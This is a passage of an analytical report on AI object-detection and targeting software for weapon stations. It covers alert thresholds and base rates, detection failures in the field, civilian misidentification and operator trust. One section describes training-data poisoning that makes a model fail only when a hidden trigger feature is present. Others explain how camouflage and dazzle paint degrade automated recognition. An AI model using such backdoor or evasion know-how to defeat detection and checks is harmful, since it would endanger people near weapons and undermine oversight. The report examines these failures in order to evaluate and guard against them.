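With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the software flags only about 10 harmless people or vehicles, and 95 / 104.9, or 91%, of the alerts are right. The 91% holds only if the software still flags 95 of the 100 hostile ones, which would take a much better detector. Raising the threshold on the old detector would also make it miss more targets. If its scores follow two equally wide bell curves, as in Kaivanto and Steel's example, the hit rate falls from 95% to 58%. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*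 (2025) likewise warns that, for surveillance systems, calculations that hold the hit rate fixed while the criteria get stricter can overstate the improvement.

The rates mean more as alerts per watch. If the 10,000 pass evenly over 24 hours, a four-hour watch gets a sixth of them.

| | 5% false-alarm rate | 0.1%, better detector | 0.1%, old detector with a higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, flagged per day | 95 | 95 | 58 |
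| Hostile, missed per day | 5 | 5 | 42 |
| Harmless, flagged per day | 495 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 16% | 91% | 85% |
| Alerts per four-hour watch | 98 | 17 | 11 |
| False alerts per watch | 83 | 2 | 2 |

At the 5% rate, an alert arrives about every two and a half minutes. The setting in the last column gives few alerts, so a gunner would probably prefer it, but it misses seven hostile people or vehicles in each watch. A buyer therefore needs both the false-alarm figure and the number of misses at the same threshold.

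A base rate of 1% is also very high for most roads. If one in 10,000 were hostile, only about 0.2% of alerts would be correct at the 5% false-alarm rate, and about 9% at the 0.1% false-alarm rate.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, found the same difficulty in software that detects computer break-ins. His hypothetical installation has roughly 100,000 events a day, two of them attacks. Even if the software catches both, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 events adds one false alarm a day, so two alarms in three are real. At one in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of alarms are real. He thought nobody would care about the alarm by then.

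Video produces even more false alarms. At 30 frames a second, a four-hour watch contains 432,000 frames, so one false box in every 10,000 frames would mean about 43 false boxes. A tracker that waits for several matches would remove only some of them.

### From 0.90 on the test set to 0.08 in the field

Rare targets also change what a score means. Test sets often contain equal numbers of each class, and Daba, McIntosh and Mahalanobis (2023), in *Adapting Classifiers To Changing Class Priors During Deployment*, point out that the resulting decisions treat all classes as equally likely. Where the proportions are different, a score has to be corrected, most easily in odds, which are p / (1 − p) for a probability p:

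field odds = test odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Here b is the share of targets in the test set and b′ their share in the field. Suppose a calibrated detector gives an object a score of 0.90, half of the test objects were targets, and 1% of those in the field are:

test odds = 0.90 / 0.10 = 9

field odds = 9 × (0.01 / 0.99) / (0.50 / 0.50) = 0.091

field probability = 0.091 / 1.091 = 0.083

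An object that scores 0.90 is therefore a target about 8% of the time. At a score of 0.99 the figure is 50%, and at 0.999 it is 91%. The last two scores would look almost the same on most screens.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves an equivalent formula and states that it holds only if nothing except the proportions changes. Targets and everything else must look as they did in the test. If the road carries tractors and the test set had none, the formula will still give a precise answer, but there will be no good reason to trust it.

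Someone must also know b′. Daba and colleagues estimate it from the classifier's own output, most simply by counting how often it reports each class. In the example of 10,000, that would give 590 alerts and a base rate of 5.9%, nearly six times the true figure. They note that the simple count works when precision and recall are about equal, and here those are 16% and 95%. Their better method also uses the error rates measured in testing. For two classes it amounts to this:

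base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

= (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.01

That estimate is exactly right, but a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate would change it a lot. If the false-alarm rate in the field were 6% and the software still assumed 5%, the estimate would be 2.1%, double the true value. A score of 0.90 would then become 0.16 instead of 0.08.

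The correction was tested on everyday photographs, with only a few of the classes the model knew in each trial. In one trial, it raised accuracy from 71% to 92%. With another network and image collection, it lowered accuracy in two of twelve trials. None of the trials involved one rare class among thousands of harmless objects, as happens on a road.

### Weighing an interruption against a miss

Once there is a reasonable estimate of the probability that an object is a target, a simple rule can settle when to alert the operator. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss and p the probability. Assume for simplicity that correct decisions cost nothing. An alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only if the object is harmless. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × M. An alert is cheaper when

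p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should alert at any probability above 1 / 20, or 5%. This can be the right policy even if most of the alerts are false, when an alert means only "look here". Elkan's version subtracts the costs of correct decisions where these aren't zero, and he notes that costs can be wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money.

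Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) state the same result in another form in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. With a calibrated model, the best threshold equals the relative weight given to a false alarm. They also show that choosing a system for its accuracy means treating false alarms and misses as equally bad. Accuracy was still the most common measure in papers at two of the three machine-learning conferences they surveyed.

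The rule concerns alerts. Firing at the wrong person is a far greater harm, but false alerts can lead to it. If one false alert in 1,000 ended with the operator shooting somebody harmless, the 495 false alerts a day in the example would lead to a wrongful shooting about every two days. F has to include that risk as well as the seconds of lost attention.

Many people would reject this arithmetic altogether. There is no agreed way to weigh a gunner's life against a driver's, and the drivers had no say in choosing one. The *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), on aviation security, acknowledges that choosing a trade-off is "an inherently subjective value judgment".

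Every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, whether or not anyone states it. Someone who sets the alert at a probability of 5% acts as if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and someone who sets it at 50% acts as if they were equally bad. Kaivanto and Steel point out that this implicit ratio is the one that would justify the threshold, and that the people who chose the threshold may never have weighed the errors that way. An engineer may have left a default of 0.5 in the code. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, reports that medical decision makers are often unable or reluctant to reveal the ratio behind their decisions, or are unaware of it.

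The reply is partly convincing, because refusing to name a ratio doesn't protect anyone on the road and makes the choice harder to challenge. But working out an implied ratio doesn't make it acceptable, and the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt applies whatever the ratio. A commander can also set a fixed limit on false alerts, regardless of the formula's result.

A quota makes the ratio even harder to see. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes targeting software that ranks people by their inferred likelihood of being a threat and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. If such software always flagged the top 100, it would flag 100 harmless people on a day when nobody in view was hostile.

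### The same threshold over a base and beside a road

Suppose a station's threshold is 0.84, on a score calibrated on data in which half the objects were targets. The maker chose this threshold for drones, and the crew now uses it on a road as well. The table applies the odds formula and the cost rule to an object whose score just reaches the threshold.

| Place | Share of objects that are targets | Chance that this object is one | What the threshold implies |
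|---|---|---|---|
| Closed airspace over a base | 1 in 2 | 84% | A false alarm is 5 times as bad as a miss |
| Road near the fighting | 1 in 100 | 5% | A miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm |
| Quiet road | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | A miss is 1,900 times as bad as a false alarm |

Most people would want something close to the reverse. Over the base, a false alarm about a gull leads to a glance or, at worst, a burst of fire whose rounds must land somewhere, while a missed drone may kill the crew within 17 seconds, so the threshold there is probably too strict. On the quiet road, a false alarm can turn a gun towards a family in a car, and there may be minutes to look again, yet the same setting allows almost any number of these alarms to avoid one miss.

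Drone defence isn't always the easy case, since drones may be far rarer than one object in two during a bird migration.

Swets and colleagues describe how laboratories took thresholds meant for screening donated blood for HIV and used them unchanged to diagnose people. Telling a healthy person that they may have HIV does far more harm than throwing away a clean pint of blood. The laboratories also used the same thresholds for groups with hugely different infection rates. A threshold set for drones could easily be carried over in the same way if a weapon station later adds "man-sized targets", as the Defense Innovation Unit's call envisages.

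Adjusting the threshold for the base rate can greatly increase false alarms where the condition is more common. Kaivanto and Steel calculate the threshold that minimizes expected losses from errors for a hypothetical tuberculosis test, using the same losses in every place. In the United States, where about 1 person in 2,000 had the disease, the test would flag 1.6% of healthy people and catch only 14% of the sick. In Lusaka province in Zambia, where about 1 in 115 had it, the test would flag 78% of healthy people and catch 96% of the sick. A healthy patient who tests positive can take another test, but the same logic applied to a gun would flag harmless people most often in the towns with the most fighters, simply because of where they live. That is a good reason to combine this way of setting the threshold with a limit on false alerts.

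### Who may move the threshold

Operators may set the threshold badly even when they know the road and the day. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, by Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, describes one experiment in which 72 engineering students set the threshold for a signal that marked products as faulty. All of them knew how common faults were and what each kind of error cost. One group also saw the hit and false-alarm rates, and another saw how often each of the signal's two indications, faulty and intact, would be right. No group chose the best settings, but the group that saw how often the indications would be right came closest. The paper also cites earlier work in which people moved a threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time.

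The participants were students inspecting imaginary products, not operators under fire, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, an operator who is allowed to change the threshold should see "16% of alerts at this site are correct" as well as "95% detected, 5% false alarms". Someone has to measure the 16% locally, because it changes with the base rate.

Buyers have neglected this before. Swets and colleagues complained in 2000 that purchasers of cockpit alarms, the military among them, had not worked out how to set thresholds, and that nobody made manufacturers consider false alarms when they did so. A buyer or reviewer of a weapon station should ask:

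- Who chose the threshold in the delivered software, and what costs did they have in mind for a miss and a false alarm?
- On which images did they choose it, and what share of the objects in those images were targets?
- How many false alerts and how many misses per watch does the maker expect at this setting, in a place like the one where the station will stand?
- Does each class have its own threshold, or does one number cover drones, vehicles and people?
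- Which other settings, such as the tracker's own score limits, affect what appears?
- Who can change the threshold: the operator, the commander, a technician, or the maker through a software update? Does a change for people or vehicles need a second person's approval?
- Does the software ever adjust the threshold or its estimate of the base rate by itself, and does the operator see when it does?
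- Does the screen show the current setting, so that a crew taking over knows whether the previous crew changed it?
- After an update to the model, does someone test the threshold again? A score of 0.84 from the new model may correspond to a different success rate.
- Does the log record the old value, the new value, the time, the person and the reason, and can the people who change settings also edit the log?
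- Does the log keep the detections that fell below the threshold? Without them, an investigator can't find out whether a different setting would have shown the operator what was there.

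## Recognising how detection fails in the field

A threshold chosen on test footage is only useful if the footage resembles what the camera sees later. When it doesn't, a real object may score below the threshold and get no box, or get the wrong label with a high score. The operator then sees either an ordinary picture of a tree line or a wrong box that looks just like a correct one.

Experimental US Air Force software for detecting missiles had worked with a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. It was then given images from a different sensor, showing several missiles from almost straight above. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) reported that the software was right about 25% of the time while its confidence was 90%. A higher confidence threshold would probably have removed few of those errors. The viewing angle, the sensor and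 the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test doesn't show which mattered most.

### Heat, weather and season

A thermal camera shows an object only if it is warmer or cooler than its background. A parked truck heats and cools at a different rate from the ground, so the two reach the same temperature at some point, often once in the morning and once in the evening. During this thermal crossover, the truck can almost vanish from the picture.

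Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, measured how often detectors miss drones in these conditions. Even with a threshold of only 0.25, their main detector missed 65.3% of drones in crossover, compared with 37.7% of the others. Crossover affected more than half of the drones in the collection. The drones' size and surroundings may explain some of the gap, since the study couldn't fully separate their effects from that of temperature.

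When thermal contrast is low, an operator may notice that the whole picture looks flat. Low contrast also leads to duplicate and overlapping boxes, missed small objects and confused classes, according to Kim and An (2025), in *Contrast-Guided Cross-Modal Distillation for Thermal Object Detection*. The crew can check the image by pointing the camera at something they know is there, such as a friendly truck. If the truck has faded too, the absence of boxes is very weak evidence that the area is empty, and the crew needs the day camera or another observer.

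Bad weather also mostly causes misses. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) compares artificial images of drones in clear weather with the same scenes in snow and other conditions, so only the weather differs. Snow lowered mean average precision (mAP) by 8.2 percentage points when a loosely fitting box counted as correct, and by 12.2 points when the box had to fit more closely. Misses increased much more than false detections, so an operator in a snowstorm may see few detections even when drones are present.

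The effect can be much larger in real use. Air Force Times reports Pentagon figures for Maven, a targeting system that uses satellite images and drone video. Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects overall, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. The figures date from 2024, so the current software may do better.

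Detection results change with the season even when the objects don't move. In *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025), a study of finding landmines from the air, mAP ranged from 29.3% at noon in May to 50.8% on January afternoons. Plant growth and sun-warmed soil are plausible reasons. A station tested during one week of winter could perform quite differently by spring, even with the same software.

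### A new place, angle or camera

Lenhard and colleagues' detector missed 11.9% of drones over water and 22.2% in open sky, but 64.3% in scenes with buildings and 67.8% in other urban scenes. Adding similar training images may not be enough to fix this, since building scenes already made up 43% of the training frames. Even within the mountain scenes, the detector found drones more reliably against the sky than against a forested slope. On screen, the box around a drone disappears when the drone drops below the skyline, although the drone is still there.

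Maven's training images emphasise deserts, and its success rate drops elsewhere, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. Accuracy can also fall with distance. When YOLOatr was tested on four vehicles 500 metres beyond its training distances, its average precision was lowest for the civilian pickup, at 16.3%, compared with 62.2% for the T-72. Safdar and colleagues suggest that the tank's larger size and stronger heat signature may explain the difference. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the recognition range of Ukrainian systems at up to 2 kilometres in optimal conditions but 1 kilometre on average in combat. A range quoted without conditions may therefore be twice what a crew gets in combat.

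Replacing the camera can cause a domain shift too. Lenhard and colleagues used two thermal cameras that had filmed the same flights from different viewpoints. On images from the sharper camera, a detector trained on that camera scored 69.0% mAP and one trained on the other camera scored 45.9%. On images from the less sharp camera, the detector trained on the sharper camera scored 61.4%, close to the 62.5% of the one trained on the less sharp camera. A maker who says that a model "transfers between cameras" should therefore say which camera it was trained on and which it was tested on.

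Detectors trained on greyscale thermal images did worst on a set of false-colour images filmed from the air. One missed 99.9% of the drones, and 97.6% of its detections were wrong. The colours may be partly responsible, though the scenes and viewing angles also differed. A gunner who switches the thermal display to another colour scheme may also change the image that reaches the detector.

Cameras also adjust their contrast to suit the scene. In one sequence, the whole picture shifted in brightness and the detector lost a drone that a person could still see. On a weapon station, a fire or a hot engine entering the frame could cause a similar shift. If the picture suddenly brightens or darkens and a box vanishes, the operator should look where the box was.

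Retraining helps with many of these problems. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) improved average precision by 4 to 23% over detectors trained only on the original locations. In *Augmentation of Atmospheric Turbulence Effects on Thermal Adapted Object Detection Models*, Uzun, Dursun and Akagündüz (2022) added simulated air turbulence to the training images, which improved detection in both turbulent and ordinary test images. But retraining requires knowing which change to prepare for, and a crew new to a valley may have no images of it.

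### Branches, dirt and vibration

When a branch or wall hides part of a vehicle, the detector can use only the visible part. A row of wheels may fit a truck as well as a personnel carrier. The confidence score usually falls, and the label may alternate between classes as different parts come into view. The score can also stay high if the visible part strongly suggests one class, even though the hidden part has a detail that would identify the vehicle, such as a red cross. Waiting until the whole vehicle is visible, or asking someone with another view, is better than trusting the label that appears most often.

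Clutter can also cause false vehicle detections. CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* reports that trees confuse the software and that glinting puddles sometimes pass for vehicles, so operators have to check automatic locks. Unlike a vehicle, a glint usually changes or disappears when the camera moves a few metres.

Newer software handles shadows and tree lines better than trackers that follow a fixed patch of pixels, according to its developers. One of them, Azhnyuk, told the Kyiv Independent that the software had raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 20% to 80% in one brigade. This result is preliminary and comes from the seller. Hits also depend on the pilot and the radio link as well as recognition, and the hit rate does not show how often the software chose a wrong object.

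Dirt on the camera window is too close to be in focus, so it tends to blur part of the picture instead of appearing as a sharp spot. Confidence scores fall as an object enters the blurred part and recover when it leaves. Turning the mount is a good check because blur from dirt stays in the same place on the screen while the scenery moves.

Vibration smears the image during each exposure. If a small drone is two pixels wide and the camera shakes by four pixels, each pixel receives the drone's light or heat for at most half of the exposure, which halves the drone's contrast with the sky. A truck 40 pixels wide loses only the sharpness of its edges. In the test videos, motion blur and video compression caused drones to drop out in some frames. If detection boxes on small objects flicker while the engine is running and settle when it stops, vibration is the likely cause.

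### Objects that aren't on the list

A detector with no class for an ambulance can still label one "T-72" with a score of 0.94, as the softmax example showed. The same happened with real images in Lenhard and colleagues' tests, where the detector's only class was "drone" and it repeatedly gave that label to aircraft. In one frame, it drew a box round an aircraft and missed the actual drone. An operator who saw that frame might have concluded that the detector was working correctly, because it reported one drone and there was one in the sky.

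*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) warns that models trained on civilian images may perform poorly on military vehicles. The reverse is more worrying for people near a weapon, because training data made up mostly of tanks and personnel carriers includes few of the tractors, buses and water trucks that use the same roads.

When the system misidentifies an object, the confidence score may fall or stay high, so the object's behaviour is often a better guide. A "drone" that crosses the sky in a long straight line may be an airliner, and a "tank" that stops at every house may be a rubbish lorry.

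### Recognising the surroundings instead of the object

A detector can learn to rely on an object's background as well as on nearby objects, such as the tracked vehicle that always stands beside the towed gun in the Army collection. If every tank in the training images stands on sand and every civilian car on asphalt, the detector can learn to tell sand from asphalt instead of tanks from cars. Its scores will be high and its labels correct while cars stay on the road, but it can mistake a car on sand for a tank and still give a high score.

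Some thermal videos have a clock, cross hairs or text drawn over the picture. In Lenhard and colleagues' tests, the detector sometimes reported drones where there were only characters, apparently because it had learned to associate characters with drones. A weapon station's display is full of such markings, so the detector should receive the picture before the software adds them.

The detector in that study also seems to have learned that drones are small. It missed 34.3% of drones whose boxes covered roughly 16 by 16 to 32 by 32 pixels, but 69.0% of those between 32 by 32 and 96 by 96. The likely reason is that larger drones made up no more than 1% of the training labels. The box around an approaching drone could therefore disappear just as the drone becomes easy to see. An operator who expects recognition to improve as a drone comes closer would find this very hard to interpret.

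A detector may have learned a shortcut, relying on the surroundings instead of the vehicle, if a box stays on a patch of ground after the vehicle has driven away or if labels appear only on certain terrain. The most direct check is to film the same place without the vehicle, and the same vehicle somewhere else. If the label stays with the place, the detector is relying on the surroundings.

### Ivy Sting 2: recognising a wreck on a known range

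At the US Army's Ivy Sting 2 exercise, held at Fort Carson, Colorado, in November 2025, soldiers trained models to report derelict vehicles as tanks. The exercise tested a new command network that passes data from sensors to headquarters and guns. In the Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), a transcript of a press call from the exercise, Major General Patrick Ellis said that the team had proved the concept against one target and that "we kind of know where that target is". The team had yet to differentiate between several targets.

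This shows that a model can learn to recognise a wreck after a week of preparation, and that its output can travel through the network and start a fire mission. Both were reasonable to test. But the model trained on wrecks in the same impact area where it was tested, so the result doesn't show whether it learned the shape of a tank, the rust on a wreck or the look of the range. A wreck also has a cold engine and no crew, and it never moves. A real tank may differ in all of these ways, while an abandoned tractor that resembles the wreck may share them.

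Nobody on the call gave an error rate. Joseph Welch, a senior civilian official, accepted that there could be false targets but said soldiers could quickly reject them because the software had already narrowed down where to look. He is probably right about false alarms, but soldiers who concentrate on the suggested places search less elsewhere, so they may not find targets the software missed. Welch also said that much depends on terrain and environment and that the Army was looking at how to adapt its models, in effect conceding that results from Colorado won't necessarily hold elsewhere.

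COTS Journal's *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* gives the companies' account of a model that detected and classified "enemy T-72 tanks" and a second program that used that output to designate the target as hostile. Soldiers then reviewed the information and decided whether to strike. This is harmless on a range, but in a war in which both sides drive T-72s, the same process would assign allegiance by vehicle type before a human had looked. The reviewer would see "hostile" on the screen even though the camera had captured only the tank's shape.

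The same models also compared images from before and after the strike to confirm the hit. If they had misclassified a tractor as a tank, they could then have reported a destroyed tank, and nothing in that report would have alerted the crew to the error. Damage assessment by the same model therefore can't serve as a check on identification.

Army exercises often use wrecks because live firing requires an expendable target in an uninhabited place. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which software searching satellite images identified a decommissioned tank and flagged it for soldiers to confirm. Successes in such exercises will therefore keep coming from empty, stationary vehicles in familiar places, however good the software is.

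The Army has since taken the network to different terrain. DVIDS's *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6* describes its use at Fort Irwin in California in July 2026, but reports no recognition rates. Striveworks, which supplied the models at Ivy Sting 2, is also extending its work to an Army division in Hawaii. Striveworks (2026) says in a press release that this "proves these capabilities can operate across very different environments and missions". The new work shows that the Army wants to try the capabilities in Hawaii, not that they perform well there. Showing that would require counts of correct labels, false alarms and misses in Hawaii, compared with the same counts from Colorado.

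### Errors about people

The military results described so far mostly concern vehicles and drones. None of them include how often software mistakes a tool for a rifle or overlooks someone who is surrendering, so a high score on tanks doesn't show that the software is reliable with people. The rates of the errors described below need to be measured separately.

Detection software can mistake a tool or camera for a weapon. If each pixel covers 4 centimetres at 400 metres, a 90-centimetre rifle appears about 22 pixels long and one or two thick, and so does a crutch, a rake handle or a folded tripod. A model that has learned "armed" from images of people carrying long, thin objects may give all of them a high score. Even if the software mistakes only 2% of tools for rifles, it will mark about six people as armed when 300 farm workers carrying tools pass during a harvest. An operator can watch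 how someone uses the object or ask for a closer view, but more frames from the same distance add little detail.

When a civilian stands beside a fighter, the dangerous error is usually a missing box, because an operator who sees one box may believe that the man inside it is alone. A detector can merge two people standing close together into one box, and it can miss a child, who at half an adult's height covers about a quarter as many pixels. The human body's core stays near 310 kelvin (37 °C), but clothing and background can reduce the contrast in a thermal image, as *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) notes. Someone in thick clothes or in front of a sun-heated wall may hardly show. The confidence score of the fighter's box doesn't fall when the detector misses the person next to him, so the operator has to search the area around the box by eye.

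**Someone who surrenders or is wounded.** A track can preserve the label "armed" after the facts have changed, even without an identity switch. Suppose software averages the scores along a track, and a man scores 0.9 for "armed" for 30 seconds. He then drops his rifle and raises his hands, and every new frame scores 0.1. The average falls to 0.5 only when

(30 × 0.9 + t × 0.1) / (30 + t) = 0.5

which gives t = 30 seconds. With a threshold of 0.5, the screen calls him armed for as long after his surrender as it did before. The longer the system has watched him, the longer it takes to change the label. An operator may see raised hands inside a box that says "armed", and the picture should then count for more than the label.

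Wounded people are also hard to detect, because a person's shape changes when they fall. A detector trained on people who walk may stop detecting a man once he is lying on the ground, or classify him as clutter. If he then moves, the software may start a new track and display him as a new arrival. Replaying the last minute of video would show that he fell.

**Uneven performance across clothing and groups.** A detector learns what people look like from the people in its training footage. The Army's DSIAC collection contains 43,200 thermal frames of people, but they come from only 24 one-minute recordings of pedestrians. A model trained on them has had little chance to learn what people look like in wheelchairs, carrying children or wearing clothing unlike the volunteers'. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions* (2025) describes a thermal dataset that researchers built to recognise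 people with restricted mobility at traffic lights.

Average recall can hide differences in detection between groups. If a detector finds 95% of 900 people in familiar clothing and 60% of 100 people in unfamiliar clothing, its overall recall is 91.5%. The 40 people it missed in the second group could all be bystanders whom the operator didn't know about. The model may also wrongly label people as armed if it associates their clothing with the fighters in its training images. Reviewers should therefore ask for the numbers of misses and false "armed" labels, separately for each group and posture likely to be in front of the gun.

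### Camouflage, decoys and altered surfaces

Camouflage lowers a target's confidence score, while a decoy attracts attention with a high one. It is hard to decide whether a good decoy counts as a detection error, because the detector has correctly recognised the shape of a tank but can't tell that it is made of plywood. Decoys waste time and ammunition, and they may draw fire towards people living nearby.

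Sources disagree about how well camouflage works against automatic targeting in war. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. CSIS credits the software with countering decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. Both may be right, since a thermal camera can detect an engine under a painted cover but not under a thick one. Matviyuk's figure is an estimate, not a test result, but he sells such systems and has little reason to understate their performance.

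One defence is to use several kinds of sensor, since hiding from all of them at once is difficult. In *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) mounted three sensors on a drone. One separates narrow bands of colour and near-infrared light, one measures polarisation (the direction in which light waves vibrate, which depends on the surface), and one measures heat. A program compares the boxes from all three. The system reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 82.7% on 3,726 sets of images showing five types of camouflaged vehicle. Each vehicle covered at most about 0.03% of the picture.

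That is a good result for such small targets, but it comes from the team's own dataset. The result measures how well the system found these vehicles, not how much the camouflage had reduced detection. The benefit also depends on having the sensors. A station with only a day camera and a thermal camera cannot measure polarisation, and both cameras may fail in fog.

Changing a vehicle's surface can also make it harder for a model to recognise. Russian forces have painted some vehicles in vivid patterns, and Todd Humphreys, quoted in UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones*, says that these vehicles no longer look like the training images. He expects any particular scheme to have "a brief shelf life", because developers can retrain the model on thousands of images of the new paint. The other side can then change the paint again, so a crew cannot know how long a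 good test result will remain valid.

Retraining can also put civilians at risk. A model retrained to detect tanks with odd colours and broken outlines may also mistake a brightly decorated truck for a tank. After each such update, testers need to count false alarms on civilian vehicles again, as well as correct detections of the newly painted tanks.

When camouflage causes a low score, an operator can see little except vehicle tracks that end at a hedge, or foliage that doesn't move in the wind. Decoys often lack engine heat, tracks or people around them. None of these signs is conclusive, because a real tank or a bus also shows no engine heat when its engine is cold.

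### Corrupted training data

Training data can be wrong by accident or because somebody tampered with it. Random labelling mistakes usually lower accuracy in ways that an ordinary test reveals. Consistent mistakes are harder to find, because the model learns them and repeats them with high confidence scores. If every ambulance in a collection is labelled "military truck", and the test images come from the same collection, the test will count the detector as correct when it identifies an ambulance as a military truck.

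A deliberately corrupted model may label ordinary images correctly and fail only when a particular feature is in view. If 10 of 10,000 test images contain that feature and the model gets all ten wrong, its accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points, which looks like chance. In the field, the model could miss a vehicle that shows the feature, or mark a harmless one as a target.

Training data can deteriorate without any enemy action. At Ivy Sting 2, Welch described soldiers' responses to the software's recommendations as "a form of reinforcement training" for the models. This is an efficient way to collect labels, but if tired soldiers accept wrong boxes because they look plausible, and the next version is trained on their answers, it will make the same mistakes with more confidence. Developers should know whether the person behind each label had confirmed what the object was or had only pressed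 "accept".

Records of who supplied and changed the images make tampering harder to conceal. Test images from an independent source can expose consistent labelling mistakes. Running the same footage through the system before and after an update shows which labels have changed. But passing these checks doesn't prove that the data is clean, because a tester can't try every feature that might trigger a wrong label.

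### Signs and checks

The scores in the table are typical, and individual cases can differ.

| Error | Cause | Score | Visible sign | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object fades from the thermal picture | It has reached the temperature of its background | Falls | Flat picture, duplicate boxes | Look at a known object, then use the day camera |
| Few boxes in snow or fog | Weather reduces contrast | Falls | A quiet screen in poor visibility | Search by eye and ask other observers |
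| Wrong or missing labels after a move | New terrain, distance or viewing angle | Falls or stays high | Boxes vanish in front of buildings or trees | Compare with test results from similar places |
| Box lost after a change of contrast | Camera adjusts to something hot or bright | Falls | Whole picture brightens or darkens | Look where the box was |
| Label alternates | Branches or a wall hide part of the object | Usually falls | Box covers only the visible part | Wait for a clear view or get another angle |
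| Boxes fail in one part of the screen | Dirt on the camera window | Falls | Blur stays put while the scenery moves | Turn the mount and clean the window |
| Small boxes flicker | Vibration | Falls in some frames | Flicker stops with the engine | Look again with the engine off |
| Unlisted object gets a listed label | No suitable class | Falls or stays high | Behaviour doesn't fit the label | Consult the class list |
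| Background gets the label | Learned shortcut | Stays high | Box remains after the vehicle leaves | Film the place without the vehicle |
| Tool marked as a weapon | Too few pixels, similar shape | Often high | The person works with the object | Get a closer view and watch its use |
| Bystander has no box | Small size, low contrast or merged boxes | No score | A figure or shadow outside the box | Search round the target by eye |
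| Surrendering person still marked "armed" | Software averages older frames | Falls slowly | Raised hands, dropped object | Trust the current picture over the label and check the latest frame's score |
| Target hidden by camouflage | Weak or unfamiliar features | Falls | Tracks that end at a hedge | Use another kind of sensor |
| Decoy marked as a target | It has the right shape | Stays high | No heat, tracks or people | Seek evidence from outside the image |
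| Consistent wrong label | Mislabelled or altered training data | Stays high | Often none | Use independent test images and compare versions |

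## What operators do with boxes and scores

Most checks on a failing detector require the operator to look at more than the box the detector draws. For two decades, researchers have tested whether operators do this, mostly in experiments with simulated weapons and small groups.

Operators can trust the system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead an operator to act on a wrong box, or to overlook a person because no box appeared. Distrust, which researchers also call algorithm aversion, leads an operator to ignore correct advice, often after many false alarms.

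### Shooting at friends without any software

People also make identification errors with no machine involved. In a study for Canada's defence research agency, *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009), 30 volunteers watched a street in a modified video game. In each round, ten friendly and ten enemy soldiers came into view one at a time, and the volunteers had to shoot only the enemies. The two sides differed in uniform, rifle, walking direction and whether they paused. The volunteers shot at more than 80% of the enemies, but also at 15 to 25% of the friends.

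In eight of the ten rounds, two figures on one side had a feature of the other side, such as a friend carrying an enemy rifle. This made no significant difference to how often volunteers shot at friends. However, an effect on two figures is hard to see in an average of ten. If volunteers shot at half of the two odd-looking friends and a fifth of the other eight, the overall rate would rise only from 20% to 26%. (The report also describes shifts in how readily people fired, but it reads its measure in the opposite direction from its own formula, so those claims are unreliable.)

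The volunteers were researchers and students, so trained infantry might do better. Still, judging an aid fairly requires comparing it with how well people do unaided.

Some aids clearly help. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) describes an experiment in which 24 volunteers did a similar task with two devices. A unit on the rifle lit up when the target was a friend, and a handheld map showed where friendly soldiers were. Each device significantly reduced shots at friends and slightly increased shots at enemies. Both supply evidence about allegiance, which a camera image often lacks. Neither can confirm an enemy, because someone who doesn't register as a friend may be a civilian or a friend with a broken transmitter.

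In a second experiment, with another 24 volunteers, the map lagged ten seconds behind the friends' real movements, so a man walking at 1.5 metres a second would be 15 metres from his position on the map. Volunteers shot at significantly more friends, even when the experimenters had told them about the delay. Describing a known fault in the manual may therefore not prevent such mistakes.

### A live threat estimate above the box

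In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (2024), Gardony, Whitig and Okano tested what happens when software marks a person and also estimates the threat. In virtual reality, one soldier at a time walked towards the participant along a city street, starting 50 or 75 metres away. His camouflage was a friendly pattern, an enemy pattern or a blend of the two. Participants had to call him friend or enemy while watching nearby windows for a civilian.

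In one block of trials, the soldier had a plain box around him. In the other two, a display above the box showed an estimate of how likely he was to be an enemy, from 0 to 100%, either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as he approached.

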